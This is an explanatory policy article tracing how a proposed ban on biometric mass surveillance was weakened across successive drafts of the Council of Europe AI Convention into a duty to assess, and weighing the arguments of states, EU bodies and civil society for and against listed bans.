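# Should the Council of Europe AI Convention have banned uses such as biometric mass surveillance?

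## The Convention and how the bans left its text

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention") is the first international treaty on AI. States that join it agree to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their obligations are stricter for AI used by their own public authorities than for AI used by companies. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's executive body of government representatives, adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

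The Convention bans no use of AI. An early draft contained bans, the first of which concerned public authorities' use of biometrics (faces, fingerprints and other bodily traits) to identify people. Campaigners wanted the treaty to outlaw what they call biometric mass surveillance, the untargeted identification or tracking of people in public places. The Convention does not define that term. Article 16(4) of the adopted text instead requires each party to assess for itself whether certain uses call for a ban, a moratorium (a temporary ban, lifted when stated conditions are met) or some other measure.

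### Who negotiated it, and what it covers

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. States outside Europe have joined some of its other treaties, such as the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and the organisation hoped that such states would join the AI Convention too.

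Work began in 2019 in the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which studied whether a treaty was possible and what it might contain. According to *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI*, an article on ai-regulation.com, the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico took part alongside the member states. CAHAI finished in December 2021 by adopting a paper that recommended a binding treaty open to states outside the region, which the Council of Europe published as *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022).

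A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in April 2022 and negotiated the text until March 2024. Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider chaired it. The European Commission represented the EU, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on the treaty. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined as observers in October 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), and Australia followed in December.

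The treaty is a framework that sets out general principles on matters such as transparency, equality and privacy, requires parties to offer remedies and manage risk, and leaves much of the detail to each party. According to the Explanatory Report, which datenrecht.ch reproduces beside the articles, the drafters meant to make existing human rights and obligations effective where AI is used, not to create new ones. They left parties free to comply through existing laws, new laws or administrative measures.

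Article 3 of the treaty sets two limits on its scope that matter for any ban. The negotiators had already settled that article in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which went to the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) for an opinion that spring.

The first concerns companies. A party must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, it need only "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose. It declares whether it will do this by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking other appropriate measures. CAIDP's adoption announcement, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), attributes this choice to differences between legal systems around the world. Stoyanova's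 *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* likewise attributes the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

The second limit concerns security. Parties do not have to apply the Convention to AI activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law. The Convention does not cover national defence at all.

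The first full draft contained neither limit in this form. It covered public and private actors alike and excluded only national defence. In December 2023 the negotiators still had three options on private actors and four on national security. So the treaty's scope was shrinking while the ban clause was weakening, and the scope determines whom a ban would bind. A ban on biometric identification would have bound a domestic intelligence service under the 2022 draft, but not necessarily under the final Article 3.

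### Six versions of one clause

The CAI worked from a series of drafts, and the clause on bans changed in most of them. The first was the chair's proposal, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dated 30 June 2022. Six months later, Schneider and the Secretariat replaced it with the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The committee's first reading produced the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and its second reading produced the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The final text is number 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series (2024).

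| Date | Text | Wording on bans | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | CAHAI's possible elements, paragraph 21 | The treaty "should provide for the possibility" of a moratorium or ban where risk is unacceptable; biometrics and social scoring "may require particular attention" | None; advice to the Committee of Ministers |
| 30 June 2022 | Zero draft, Articles 13 and 14 | Article 13: the possibility of a ban, as a last resort. Article 14: listed practices "shall be banned" | Would have bound parties to outlaw the listed uses and to have a power to ban others |
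| 6 January 2023 | Revised zero draft, Article 24(3) | "the possibility of imposing a moratorium or ban on certain applications" | Would have bound parties to have a power to ban; no use named |
| 7 July 2023 | Working draft, Article 15(3) | "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" | Would have bound parties to set up mechanisms; a chair's proposal, not yet discussed |
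| 18 December 2023 | Second-reading draft, Article 16(3) | Same sentence as in July | Same duty, but the whole article in square brackets, as text not yet agreed |
| March 2024, adopted 17 May 2024 | Final wording, Article 16(4) | "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" | Binds parties to make an assessment |

### What CAHAI asked for and what the chair wrote

CAHAI asked for a treaty under which states could impose bans, not for the bans themselves. In its possible elements for the treaty, it singled out two kinds of system: AI that uses biometrics to identify or categorise people or to infer their characteristics or emotions, "in particular if they lead to mass surveillance", and social scoring that decides who gets access to essential services. It recommended only that these receive attention, "taking into account possible legitimate exceptions", and wanted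 a ban only if careful examination found no other feasible and equally efficient measure. Several civil society organisations that had worked with CAHAI said in a joint statement that its recommendations "fall far short" of what was needed.

The zero draft turned that paragraph into two articles of very different strength. Article 13 put CAHAI's request into treaty language, much of it word for word. It required parties to make it legally possible to impose a full or partial moratorium or ban on AI systems that posed an unacceptable risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties were to consider a moratorium or ban only where they had objectively identified the risk and no other measure could mitigate it. They also had to set up independent review procedures, so that a ban could end once the risk had fallen far enough or a remedy had been found. All of this depended on a risk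 methodology in an appendix that contained only the words "Under development".

Article 14 had no such conditions. It opened "The following artificial intelligence practices shall be banned" and went on to three items:

1. public authorities' use of AI systems "using biometrics to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals";
2. social scoring to determine access to essential services, where it led to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that was unjustified or out of proportion to people's behaviour;
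3. any other use by public authorities for purposes that are incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, pursue no legitimate aim and are not necessary in a democratic society.

The first item is the one people have in mind when they regret the loss of a ban on biometric mass surveillance, but it was oddly drafted. It dropped CAHAI's reference to mass surveillance and its allowance for legitimate exceptions, and it was not limited to public places, identification at a distance or untargeted searches. It certainly covered campaigners' main target, but it also covered much that few of them were complaining about. Read literally, it would have stopped a police laboratory from using AI software to match a fingerprint from a burglary, or a public hospital from using face recognition to identify an unconscious patient. Because it covered only public authorities, it would not have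 applied to a supermarket chain or stadium owner scanning every visitor's face for its own purposes.

If a red line is a use that the law prohibits without weighing each case, the third item was hardly one. Somebody has to weigh each case to decide whether the use pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society.

Article 26 of the same draft ruled out reservations, the declarations by which a state joins a treaty but exempts itself from part of it, so a state could not have opted out of Article 14 that way. But no state had agreed to any of the draft, whose title page is marked "Proposal by the Chair" and "Restricted". The negotiators therefore declined to build on a proposal rather than withdrawing a ban they had once accepted.

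### From listed bans to a power to ban

The committee discussed the zero draft once in plenary, on 21–23 September 2022, when delegations also had a draft explanatory report. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) summarises the case made there for Article 14. Schneider and the Secretariat explained that authorities should judge AI systems case by case and that states needed some latitude on a question as sensitive as red lines. The draft therefore defined certain "potentially prohibited" practices and added a general power to ban, so that the treaty could deal with systems not yet thought of. The meeting report gives "certain emotion recognition and social scoring techniques" as examples. It does not mention biometric identification by public authorities, the broadest item on the list, and "potentially prohibited" is much softer than "shall be banned". The drafters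 may already have regarded the list as negotiable, or the minute-taker may just have been brief.

At that meeting, some delegations asked questions or stated positions about red lines and the difference between "significant" and "unacceptable" risk. The report does not name them or give their views on this point, though it records broader worries about burdens on innovation and about a text written from too European a perspective.

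By 6 January 2023, the revised zero draft had dropped Article 14. It kept only one sentence on bans, in an article on risk management, under which each party would provide for the possibility of a moratorium or ban on certain applications where its competent domestic authority considered this "appropriate and necessary". The revision also removed the phrase "unrestricted mass surveillance", which the zero draft's preamble had given as an example of harmful practice.

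The new sentence was more permissive towards bans than the old Article 13 in one respect. It dropped the last-resort test and the review procedures, so a national authority could have banned a system without first showing that no milder measure would work. But states can ban systems without a treaty's permission, and both drafts expressly let any party protect people more widely than the treaty required. The new sentence would have added a duty to keep a legal route to a ban open, with an authority competent to use it, but would not have required any state to ban anything.

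The date of this first retreat is fairly well documented, but the reason is not. The list was in the text that delegations read in September and missing from the one they received in January, days before their next meeting. At that meeting, Schneider apologised for the late delivery; the drafting had ended only the week before. According to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), he told the committee that the revised draft reflected comments from all delegations, including observers, made before and during the September meeting. The report does not link any comment to Article 14 or mention the deletion.

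Only a little can be inferred from that. The EU is unlikely to have pressed for the deletion at the September meeting, where its delegation said that neither the Commission nor any EU member state could yet take an official position on the draft because the EU had no negotiating mandate. It had the mandate by January, and there is no record of whether it sent comments in between. The committee's instructions may also have played a part, since a list of prohibited practices does not fit them well. On 30 June 2022, the date on the zero draft, the Committee of Ministers had told the CAI to write a treaty "focused on general common principles, conducive to innovation" and open to non-member states, as quoted by EU Monitor.

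The deletion was also not formally final. The committee accepted the revised draft as its working basis without prejudice to delegations' positions on the changes or on the original provisions, so any delegation could have asked to restore Article 14. None of the later drafts contains it, even in square brackets or as an option.

### From mechanisms to an assessment

The working draft of July 2023 made the surviving sentence somewhat firmer. It would have required parties to take the legislative or other measures needed to set up mechanisms for a moratorium, a ban "or other appropriate measures" on uses considered incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The last option let states stop short of a ban, but they would still have had to set up some mechanism. An asterisk marked the article as a proposal by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed.

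The October plenary examined only the first four chapters, and the ban clause was in the fifth, so delegations discussed it in December. They asked whether it was enough to define red lines for unacceptable AI practices. The Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) links this question to a proposed duty to shut down AI systems once human control was no longer possible. The committee adopted neither a list of unacceptable practices nor the shutdown duty. The July sentence is unchanged in the draft of 18 December, where it appears as Article 16(3).

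Three months later the December sentence had become Article 16(4), and the duty to create mechanisms had become a duty to "assess the need" for a measure. The new text also leaves each party to decide whether a use is incompatible with human rights, since it applies "where it considers such uses" incompatible; the earlier version did not specify who decides. The clause now covers slightly more uses, because conflict with human rights, democracy *or* the rule of law is enough. Read literally, it requires a state that has already judged a use incompatible with human rights to consider whether to act. How much a state must do to meet that duty is a legal question, but it can plainly comply without having any procedure for banning a use.

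This second retreat happened between 18 December 2023 and 14 March 2024, when the CAI's last negotiating session ended. The Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024), on the January session, mentions proposals on "various aspect" of risk management in Article 16 but describes none of them. It also refers to a summary of discussion from the 17 and 18 January meeting of the Drafting Group, the smaller circle of prospective parties that wrote the text. That summary and the papers of the group's next meeting, on 8 February, are likely places to find any written explanation of why an assessment replaced mechanisms.

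Time was short because the organisation wanted the treaty ready for its 75th anniversary in May. In January, Schneider had asked delegations to stop making new proposals and look for compromises on the open issues. The Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024) records that the committee approved the text as revised by the Drafting Group, then heard a statement of concern about the contents and the process from ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions. The report gives no reason for the new wording of the ban clause. PACE proposed a different wording in April, but the text the ministers adopted in May still contained only a duty to assess.

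## The case for writing bans into the treaty

Critics of Article 16(4) disagreed about what should replace it. Some wanted the Convention itself to ban specific uses of AI. Others wanted common criteria for states to use in deciding what to ban, or only a duty to have a working procedure for imposing bans. The Council of Europe's own bodies mostly asked for criteria or a procedure, so their criticism of the clause does not show that they wanted to restore the zero draft's list.

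### Uses that might fail in every case

Human rights law usually judges surveillance case by case. A government needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and the measure must be necessary and proportionate to that aim. An outright ban is hard to justify unless a use of AI would fail this test in almost all circumstances.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent EU institution that oversees data protection in EU bodies and advises on new EU measures, argued that the treaty should ban several uses of AI. In August 2022 the European Commission had asked EU governments to authorise it to negotiate the treaty, but its proposed negotiating instructions did not mention prohibited systems. In the EDPS's *Opinion 20/2022 on the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022), Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski recommended adding a prohibition, with an indicative list of banned uses.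 The list included automated recognition of human features, such as faces, gait, voice or typing patterns, in publicly accessible spaces "in any context", with no exception for the police. It also included social scoring by companies as well as authorities, using biometrics to sort people by ethnicity or political orientation, predicting crimes from personal profiles, and most emotion recognition.

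The reasons for a ban came from a 2021 joint opinion on the draft EU AI Act by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the European Data Protection Board, the body of national data protection authorities. A biometric identification system in a railway station processes the data of everyone who walks past in order to find a few people. Most passers-by do not notice, and nobody had worked out how to inform them properly or let them exercise their rights in time. Once people stop expecting to be anonymous in public, they may be less willing to demonstrate, meet or speak freely.

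Lack of notice is probably the best argument for a fixed rule over case-by-case review. Review often starts with a complaint, and someone who never learns that a camera compared their face with a watchlist is unlikely to complain. Reviewing deployments one at a time can also miss their combined effect, since a hundred together could end anonymity even if no single one seems to.

These arguments do not depend on the software making mistakes, and that becomes more important as the software improves. London's Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces in a pilot in Croydon and reported one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The force had not released its full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the figure. If it is right, misidentification is a weak reason for banning such a system. The EDPS's objection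 would still apply, because the police scanned a very large number of people to find a small number on a list.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, whom campaigners cite in support of bans, took a more conditional view. Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024) summarises the 2021 report on privacy in which the High Commissioner called for bans on AI applications that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. For remote biometric recognition in public spaces, however, the High Commissioner called for a moratorium, at least until the authorities could show that it complied with privacy standards and had no discriminatory effects or serious accuracy problems. This leaves open the possibility that a state could one day meet the conditions, which the EDPS's ban does not.

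The Council of Europe already had expert guidance on the question. In January 2021, the committee that oversees Convention 108, its 1981 data protection treaty, issued *Guidelines on Facial Recognition* (2021). Experts from 55 states sit on the committee, according to the Council of Europe press release *Facial recognition* (2021). The committee wanted to keep private companies from using facial recognition in places that people can freely enter, such as shopping malls, whether for marketing or security, because walking through such a place is not consent. It also wanted states to prohibit linking emotion recognition to hiring, insurance or education.

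The experts treated police use differently. They called for democratic debate on live face recognition in public, and possibly a moratorium "pending complete analysis", but they also set out how police could use it lawfully. A law would lay down criteria for watchlists, and the police would have to show that each deployment was strictly necessary and proportionate given its place and timing.

The guidelines support only part of the case for bans. They do not bind states, but they show that government experts could agree on specific prohibitions, including one on face scanning by shops. For police use, which troubles campaigners most, the same experts chose conditions rather than a ban. The zero draft's biometric item, by contrast, banned the practice for public authorities but did not cover companies.

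### What campaigners asked for

In September 2022, the CAI's Secretariat gathered written comments on the zero draft, and several organisations welcomed Article 14 while asking for more. Their comments, in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention* (2022), also show some confusion about what the biometric item banned. The words "identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals" naturally cover identifying people, but they can also be read as covering only the identification, categorisation or inference of *emotions*.

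The International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers that defends human rights, feared that the item covered only emotion recognition, and proposed wording that plainly included identifying individuals. ALLAI, an independent organisation that promotes responsible AI, described the item as a "(narrow) ban on emotion recognition". CAHAI's paper supports the wider reading, because it mentioned identification separately. However, Schneider and the Secretariat gave delegations emotion recognition as their example that month, which fits the narrow reading. On that reading, the zero draft would not have banned face scanning in public.

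ALLAI proposed a much wider text, covering biometric recognition in public and private spaces, online and offline, when used to pick somebody out of a database, to sort people by traits such as ethnicity or political orientation, or to assess their personality, emotions or intentions. The only exception was for healthcare, under strict conditions. ALLAI also wanted to delete the words "by public authorities". It argued that private companies rival governments in power, and that a ban on governments alone could concentrate still more power in large technology firms. ALLAI's text would have closed the gap that the zero draft left for companies, but it would also have covered routine police forensics.

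Some commenters did not want the item to be absolute. The Istanbul Bar Association suggested considering a limited policing exception for purposes such as public safety, though it too asked why the item singled out public authorities. Microsoft wanted face recognition to remain available to the police under strict legal safeguards, including accuracy tests across demographic groups and a published policy on how and where officers would use it.

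After Article 14 disappeared, campaigners asked for less. EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reports that ALLAI, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups wrote to the CAI's chair in July 2023 to ask for clear guidelines and criteria for prohibiting unacceptable systems. They listed this third among their priorities, after a broad treaty without blanket exemptions and after mandatory impact assessments that the public could read.

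By early 2024, the main dispute was over the treaty's scope. On 23 January, CAIDP sought support for a citizens' declaration on the negotiations, and its notice referred readers to a news report about an exemption for the private sector. AlgorithmWatch published its *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) on 5 March. The signatories demanded that the Convention cover the public and private sectors equally and that negotiators reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence, but they did not ask for bans.

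Campaigners also wrote to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, arguing that the United States should seek an exception from provisions that clashed with its own law rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards (quoted in Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, 2024, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*). Exceptions could also have addressed the concern that a list of bans would drive states away, although the treaty would have had to allow them.

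Putting the treaty's scope first made sense even for people who mainly wanted bans. AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI* (2024), the press release for the March letter, gave face recognition in public spaces as an example of a use that states might exempt on national security grounds. Still, the letter that more than 90 organisations sent the negotiators before their last session did not mention prohibited uses.

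Amnesty International made bans its first demand in a submission to PACE and the Committee of Ministers dated 11 April 2024, four weeks after the CAI had approved the text. It called for explicit bans on AI used for public facial recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, and on tools that profile migrants and refugees in violation of their rights. It called leaving each state to assess the need for a ban "an inadequate approach" to technologies it considered fundamentally incompatible with human rights.

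In an annex, Amnesty International went further and called on governments to ban the development, production, sale and use of biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, including by private actors. It also wanted to outlaw systems that build face databases by scraping images from the internet or CCTV. The zero draft had banned only uses. A ban on making or selling a technology is harder to write, because much the same matching software can both check a traveller against a passport photograph and search a crowd.

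### One rule for developers and governments

The EDPS, which took part in the negotiations as a member of the EU delegation, returned to the subject in a public statement on 11 March 2024, the day the CAI's final session opened. It was "deeply concerned" that the draft contained no red lines (EDPS, 2024). The draft and its commentary also lacked criteria or examples to guide states in applying the provisions. Because the provisions were so general and declaratory, the EDPS expected states to apply them differently. Named prohibitions would send a strong political message and let developers, providers and users know in advance what they could not do. A company selling face recognition in ten countries would then face one rule on a prohibited use instead of ten national assessments.

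National law still offers little of that certainty. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Letter to Convenor Criminal Justice Committee* (2026) reports that no country has passed comprehensive primary legislation dedicated to police use of live face recognition in public. Police forces instead work under a mix of data protection law, human rights law and codes of practice. Broader laws such as the EU AI Act do cover the practice, but states have been slow to settle the question on their own.

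A list of bans gives legal certainty only if people can tell what it bans. Two specialist organisations worried that the biometric item in the zero draft did not cover identification, and a police force or software supplier would have had the same doubt. Legal certainty is therefore a much better argument for a carefully drafted ban than for restoring Article 14.

The EDPS also cited as a precedent the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine, which has an additional protocol that prohibits the cloning of human beings. The protocol shows that a human rights treaty can outlaw a particular use of a technology. It is weaker evidence that states would have agreed to a ban in the AI Convention, since no government was cloning people when the protocol opened for signature in 1998, while police forces were already using face recognition in 2024. A state can join the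 main treaty without joining the protocol, so under this model states that want a ban need not wait for those that do not.

The EDPS made a weaker argument when it recalled that red lines had received very broad support in CAHAI. Whatever members said in discussion, CAHAI adopted a paper that recommended only that the treaty make bans possible.

### Leaving each state to judge itself

Article 16(4) lets each party decide what is incompatible with human rights, so it requires little of a government that has just bought a network of face recognition cameras. Such a government has presumably persuaded itself that the network is lawful, and if so, it need not assess whether a ban is needed. The clause is therefore weakest in the countries where campaigners most want it to work. Council of Europe members also answer to the European Court of Human Rights, but parties from outside Europe do not.

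Common criteria for bans would reduce this problem without naming any specific use. In a statement published on 13 March 2024, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, Dunja Mijatović, called it essential that the Convention establish clear criteria for "identifying and banning unacceptable risks" across the states that joined. She also called for unambiguous obligations, which she presented as a long-held position. Her office had issued recommendations on AI in 2019 and 2023.

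A day later, the human rights institutions' network ENNHRI made a similar complaint in its statement to the final session, which Ævarsdóttir reproduces. It objected to the treatment of companies and national security, then gave "clear and unambiguous criteria for bans" as an example of what the draft lacked. Global Partners Digital (2024), which had followed the talks, was "cautiously optimistic" about the treaty overall but counted the lack of red lines and unambiguous criteria among its gaps.

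Neither Mijatović nor ENNHRI spelled out the criteria in these statements, so their request is hard to evaluate. A criterion such as "indiscriminate scanning of people in public places" would amount to a ban, while "disproportionate interference with privacy" would leave each government to make the same judgement as before.

PACE had the last formal opportunity to change the clause. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian, drafted its opinion as rapporteur for the committee on legal affairs and human rights. She understood the disappointment over red lines, and noted that the draft Explanatory Report contained no objective criteria or examples of prohibited uses. But she did not propose a list of prohibited uses, and limited herself to amendments that seemed reasonable given the structure, nature and purpose of the text states had already agreed.

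She objected that Article 16(4) left states "too much leeway" and proposed going back to stronger language from the earlier drafts. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) adopted her amendment on 18 April 2024 in Opinion 303, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024). Under the amendment, each party would take legislative or other measures to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium, a ban or limitations" on incompatible uses.

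This was close to the December 2023 draft, with the small improvement of replacing "other appropriate measures" with "limitations". A government might describe a training course for police officers as an appropriate measure, but it could hardly describe the course as a limitation on face recognition.

Ævarsdóttir expected the amendment to do more than its words required. She explained that states should prohibit, suspend or limit any practice that domestic authorities or the Conference of the Parties, the future meeting of states bound by the treaty, considered incompatible. But the amendment only required states to set up mechanisms, which they could then leave unused. It also did not specify who would decide whether a use was incompatible. PACE's amendment would have made it harder for governments to ignore the question, but it would not have outlawed biometric mass surveillance anywhere.

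PACE's amendment on national security might have mattered as much for face recognition. It would have replaced the exemption with a power to restrict the Convention only for activities necessary to protect national security or defence. A government could not then have escaped the treaty merely by citing a security interest. Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise on companies. PACE instead urged the Council of Europe's members, when ratifying the Convention, to apply its principles and obligations in full to private actors.

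The Committee of Ministers kept the weaker wording of Article 16(4) when it adopted the Convention a month later. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had represented a conference of international NGOs in the CAI. In *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted*, it regretted the missed chance and argued that the PACE committee's amendments, which the UN High Commissioner had echoed, could have significantly improved the treaty.

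Ævarsdóttir had hoped the CAI would fill the gap later with other instruments, binding or not. She also suggested that the Conference of the Parties could give examples of prohibited uses when it interpreted the clause, and that national oversight bodies could propose lists. The adopted text leaves all these options open. But the Conference can only make recommendations, and a new treaty or protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it.

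## The case against a list of bans, and what states did

Seven of the Council of Europe's 46 member states and Japan, an observer, had commented in writing on the zero draft by 8 September 2022, two weeks before the committee discussed it. The Council of Europe's compilation of these comments is the best direct evidence of what governments thought of Article 14, but it is limited. It includes no comments from the United States or Canada, and Malta and Sweden are the only EU members in it.

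### Banning an activity or a technology

Malta agreed that states should regulate social scoring, but thought such rules "out of place in the regulation of technology". It objected that the draft banned only the use of AI in social scoring, not the activity itself. For example, a housing office might turn families away because of a score based on their unrelated behaviour. That is just as wrong when a clerk works out the score by hand, but a treaty on AI would not cover that case.

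The argument works well for social scoring but less well for face recognition in public. No police force could compare every face in a railway station with a long watchlist without software, so banning the software has much the same effect as banning the activity. Malta's point is also compatible with a ban in another treaty, such as one on data protection or policing.

Switzerland asked for something similar, which it called "technology neutrality". It wanted the treaty to address the harmful effects of AI rather than AI itself wherever possible, and to give states as much freedom as possible to design their national mechanisms. These were general comments rather than objections to Article 14, and Switzerland accepted that governments' own use of AI might need specific requirements. The Council of Europe now applies the same principle to the finished treaty, describing it as "essentially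 technology-neutral" so that it will last.

A list of named uses can become outdated. The zero draft dates from five months before ChatGPT's release, and a list written then would have reflected the concerns of that summer. States would have had to agree on any change to it and then ratify that change. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) draws on seven interviews, mostly with people who took part in the talks. It attributes the durability of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime to its focus on rights and principles instead of specific technologies.

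But the Budapest Convention is an awkward example for opponents of lists, because it contains one. It obliges its parties to criminalise specific acts, such as breaking into computers and intercepting private data. That list has lasted since 2001 because it describes conduct in fairly general terms. A ban on untargeted identification of people in public places could be written the same way. The risk that a list will become outdated is a good reason to include a general power to ban alongside it, as the zero draft did, but it is not a reason to leave out existing harmful practices.

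### Doubts about whether the list would work

Japan objected on practical grounds. It listed sixteen provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and whose feasibility it doubted, including the two paragraphs of Article 13 and the three items of Article 14. No other government opposed the bans as plainly in writing. But Japan gave no separate reason for listing these five provisions, and it had the same doubts about much of the rest of the draft, including the basic duty to assess risks.

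Sweden asked why the drafters had chosen biometrics and social scoring. The draft commentary called them "a few examples of the systems which may require particular attention", so the choice did not seem final to Sweden. It asked how states would settle the list if they were to do so later. The question was fair because the article said the practices "shall be banned". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) observed the talks for business. After the September meeting, ICC's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* told its members that the treaty might lead to bans on AI in certain contexts, but that the method was still undecided.

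Türkiye wanted the text to settle more of the question, whereas Switzerland wanted to leave states room. Türkiye found the draft too high-level and wanted the committee to bring in CAHAI's more detailed work, especially on risk levels and on bans and moratoriums. This was not necessarily a request for more bans, since CAHAI itself had not recommended any.

Microsoft made the fullest case for regulating police face recognition instead of banning it. It argued that the same system carries different risks in different settings, so somebody has to assess each use. It wanted accuracy tests and published policies from the police. It also proposed that suppliers let outsiders test their systems and that police forces test them again in working conditions. Although it opposed a general ban, it wanted to prohibit using the technology on the basis of legally protected characteristics such as religion,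 political views or race. Its other safeguards would help with misidentification and secrecy, but they would not address the European Data Protection Supervisor's objection that the police scan everyone to find a few.

### The diplomatic case

The other arguments against a list were mostly about getting states to join. Governments can commit only to what their own institutions can carry out. According to Hoxtell, the US Congress was still debating its approach to AI, so the Biden administration's negotiators had to stay within existing law and executive orders. A general principle lets each state comply through the laws it already has, while a ban may require a new law. States that want to go further can add a protocol once the general treaty exists.

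Probably the best argument for leaving out the list is that it might have added little inside the EU, where the AI Act was already bringing in prohibitions, while keeping Japan or the United States from joining. Hoxtell reports that the European Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, preferred broad participation to an ambitious text that few states would join. European negotiators accepted looser terms to get a treaty with global reach.

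That reasoning holds only if the list was an obstacle for the states the negotiators hoped to attract, and if those states then join.

### What the United States, Britain and Canada opposed

The United States got its way on much of the treaty, but it campaigned mainly over the coverage of private companies rather than over the bans. Luca Bertuzzi's Euractiv report *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023) describes an American effort, supported by the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel, to limit the treaty to public bodies. In mid-2023 the US delegation proposed that the treaty cover only AI used by a state or on its behalf, unless the state declared that it would go further. By January 2024, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the dispute had led the United States, Canada, Israel,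 Japan and the UK to threaten not to sign.

This dispute is weak evidence of what they thought of the biometric ban, which applied only to public authorities. The United States was willing to accept binding rules on governments' own use of AI. According to Hoxtell, officials in the Biden administration saw the treaty as a way for democracies to agree on what states should and should not do with AI.

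US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses, partly because that would make it harder for governments that disrespect human rights to join. The European Commission had no mandate for this and refused, and the Americans gave way. Under the US proposal, the treaty would have covered an intelligence service's face recognition cameras.

Evidence that these three governments opposed bans is much harder to find. Hoxtell attributes the demand for explicit prohibitions to civil society and does not record how any government responded. The United States wanted high-level principles and flexibility, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed list of bans, but it could have objected to detailed duties and still accepted one or two bans.

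The UK commented on the zero draft. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* describes the comments as "initial official-level views" from a period between two administrations. They raised concerns about innovation and unnecessary burdens on companies. Unlike several other delegations' comments, they did not call for the treaty to cover the private sector. Statewatch's summary does not mention bans. Canada's documented positions are its support for the United States in the dispute over whether the treaty should cover companies and its preference for a flexible text. Of the governments involved in that dispute, only Japan is on record as opposing the bans.

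### Drafting behind closed doors

The record is thin partly because the United States requested a closed drafting group, "to avoid countries' positions becoming public", in the words of a Euractiv report quoted by Statewatch. The same report, which relied on anonymous sources, said that the committee never formally decided this. Under pressure from a government whose signature it wanted, the Secretariat wrote the American proposal into the minutes as if the committee had agreed to it.

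The groups left outside included AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis and the Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*. AlgorithmWatch had joined about 177 organisations in calling for an outright ban on biometric recognition. Intentionally or not, the closed group shut out some of the people most likely to argue for Article 14. The excluded organisations could still speak in plenary sessions and comment on drafts, but Hoxtell reports that they had too little time to do either properly.

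Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* points out that civil society took part when states modernised the Council's data protection convention. For the AI convention, the drafting group was closed, which officials defended as faster and more candid after leaks had complicated the talks. Hoxtell found that the European Commission at first favoured open drafting but gave in when some EU governments sided with the United States and the United Kingdom.

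The chair's revised draft had already dropped the list of bans when negotiations on that text began, so the closed group does not explain its removal. The group is much more relevant to how the clause was later weakened to a duty to assess. If any government asked for that change, it probably did so with no outside observers present.

### The EU waits for its own law

In August 2022, after the zero draft had circulated, the European Commission wrote to EU governments telling them to "refrain from engaging further in the negotiations", according to a Euractiv report that Statewatch quotes. The Commission wanted to finish the AI Act first. The letter may be why so few EU members sent comments, and it left the discussion of Article 14 that September without most of the governments then negotiating prohibitions in Brussels. CAIDP and other campaign groups objected to the delay, telling the EU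 that "there is no pause button for the deployment of AI systems."

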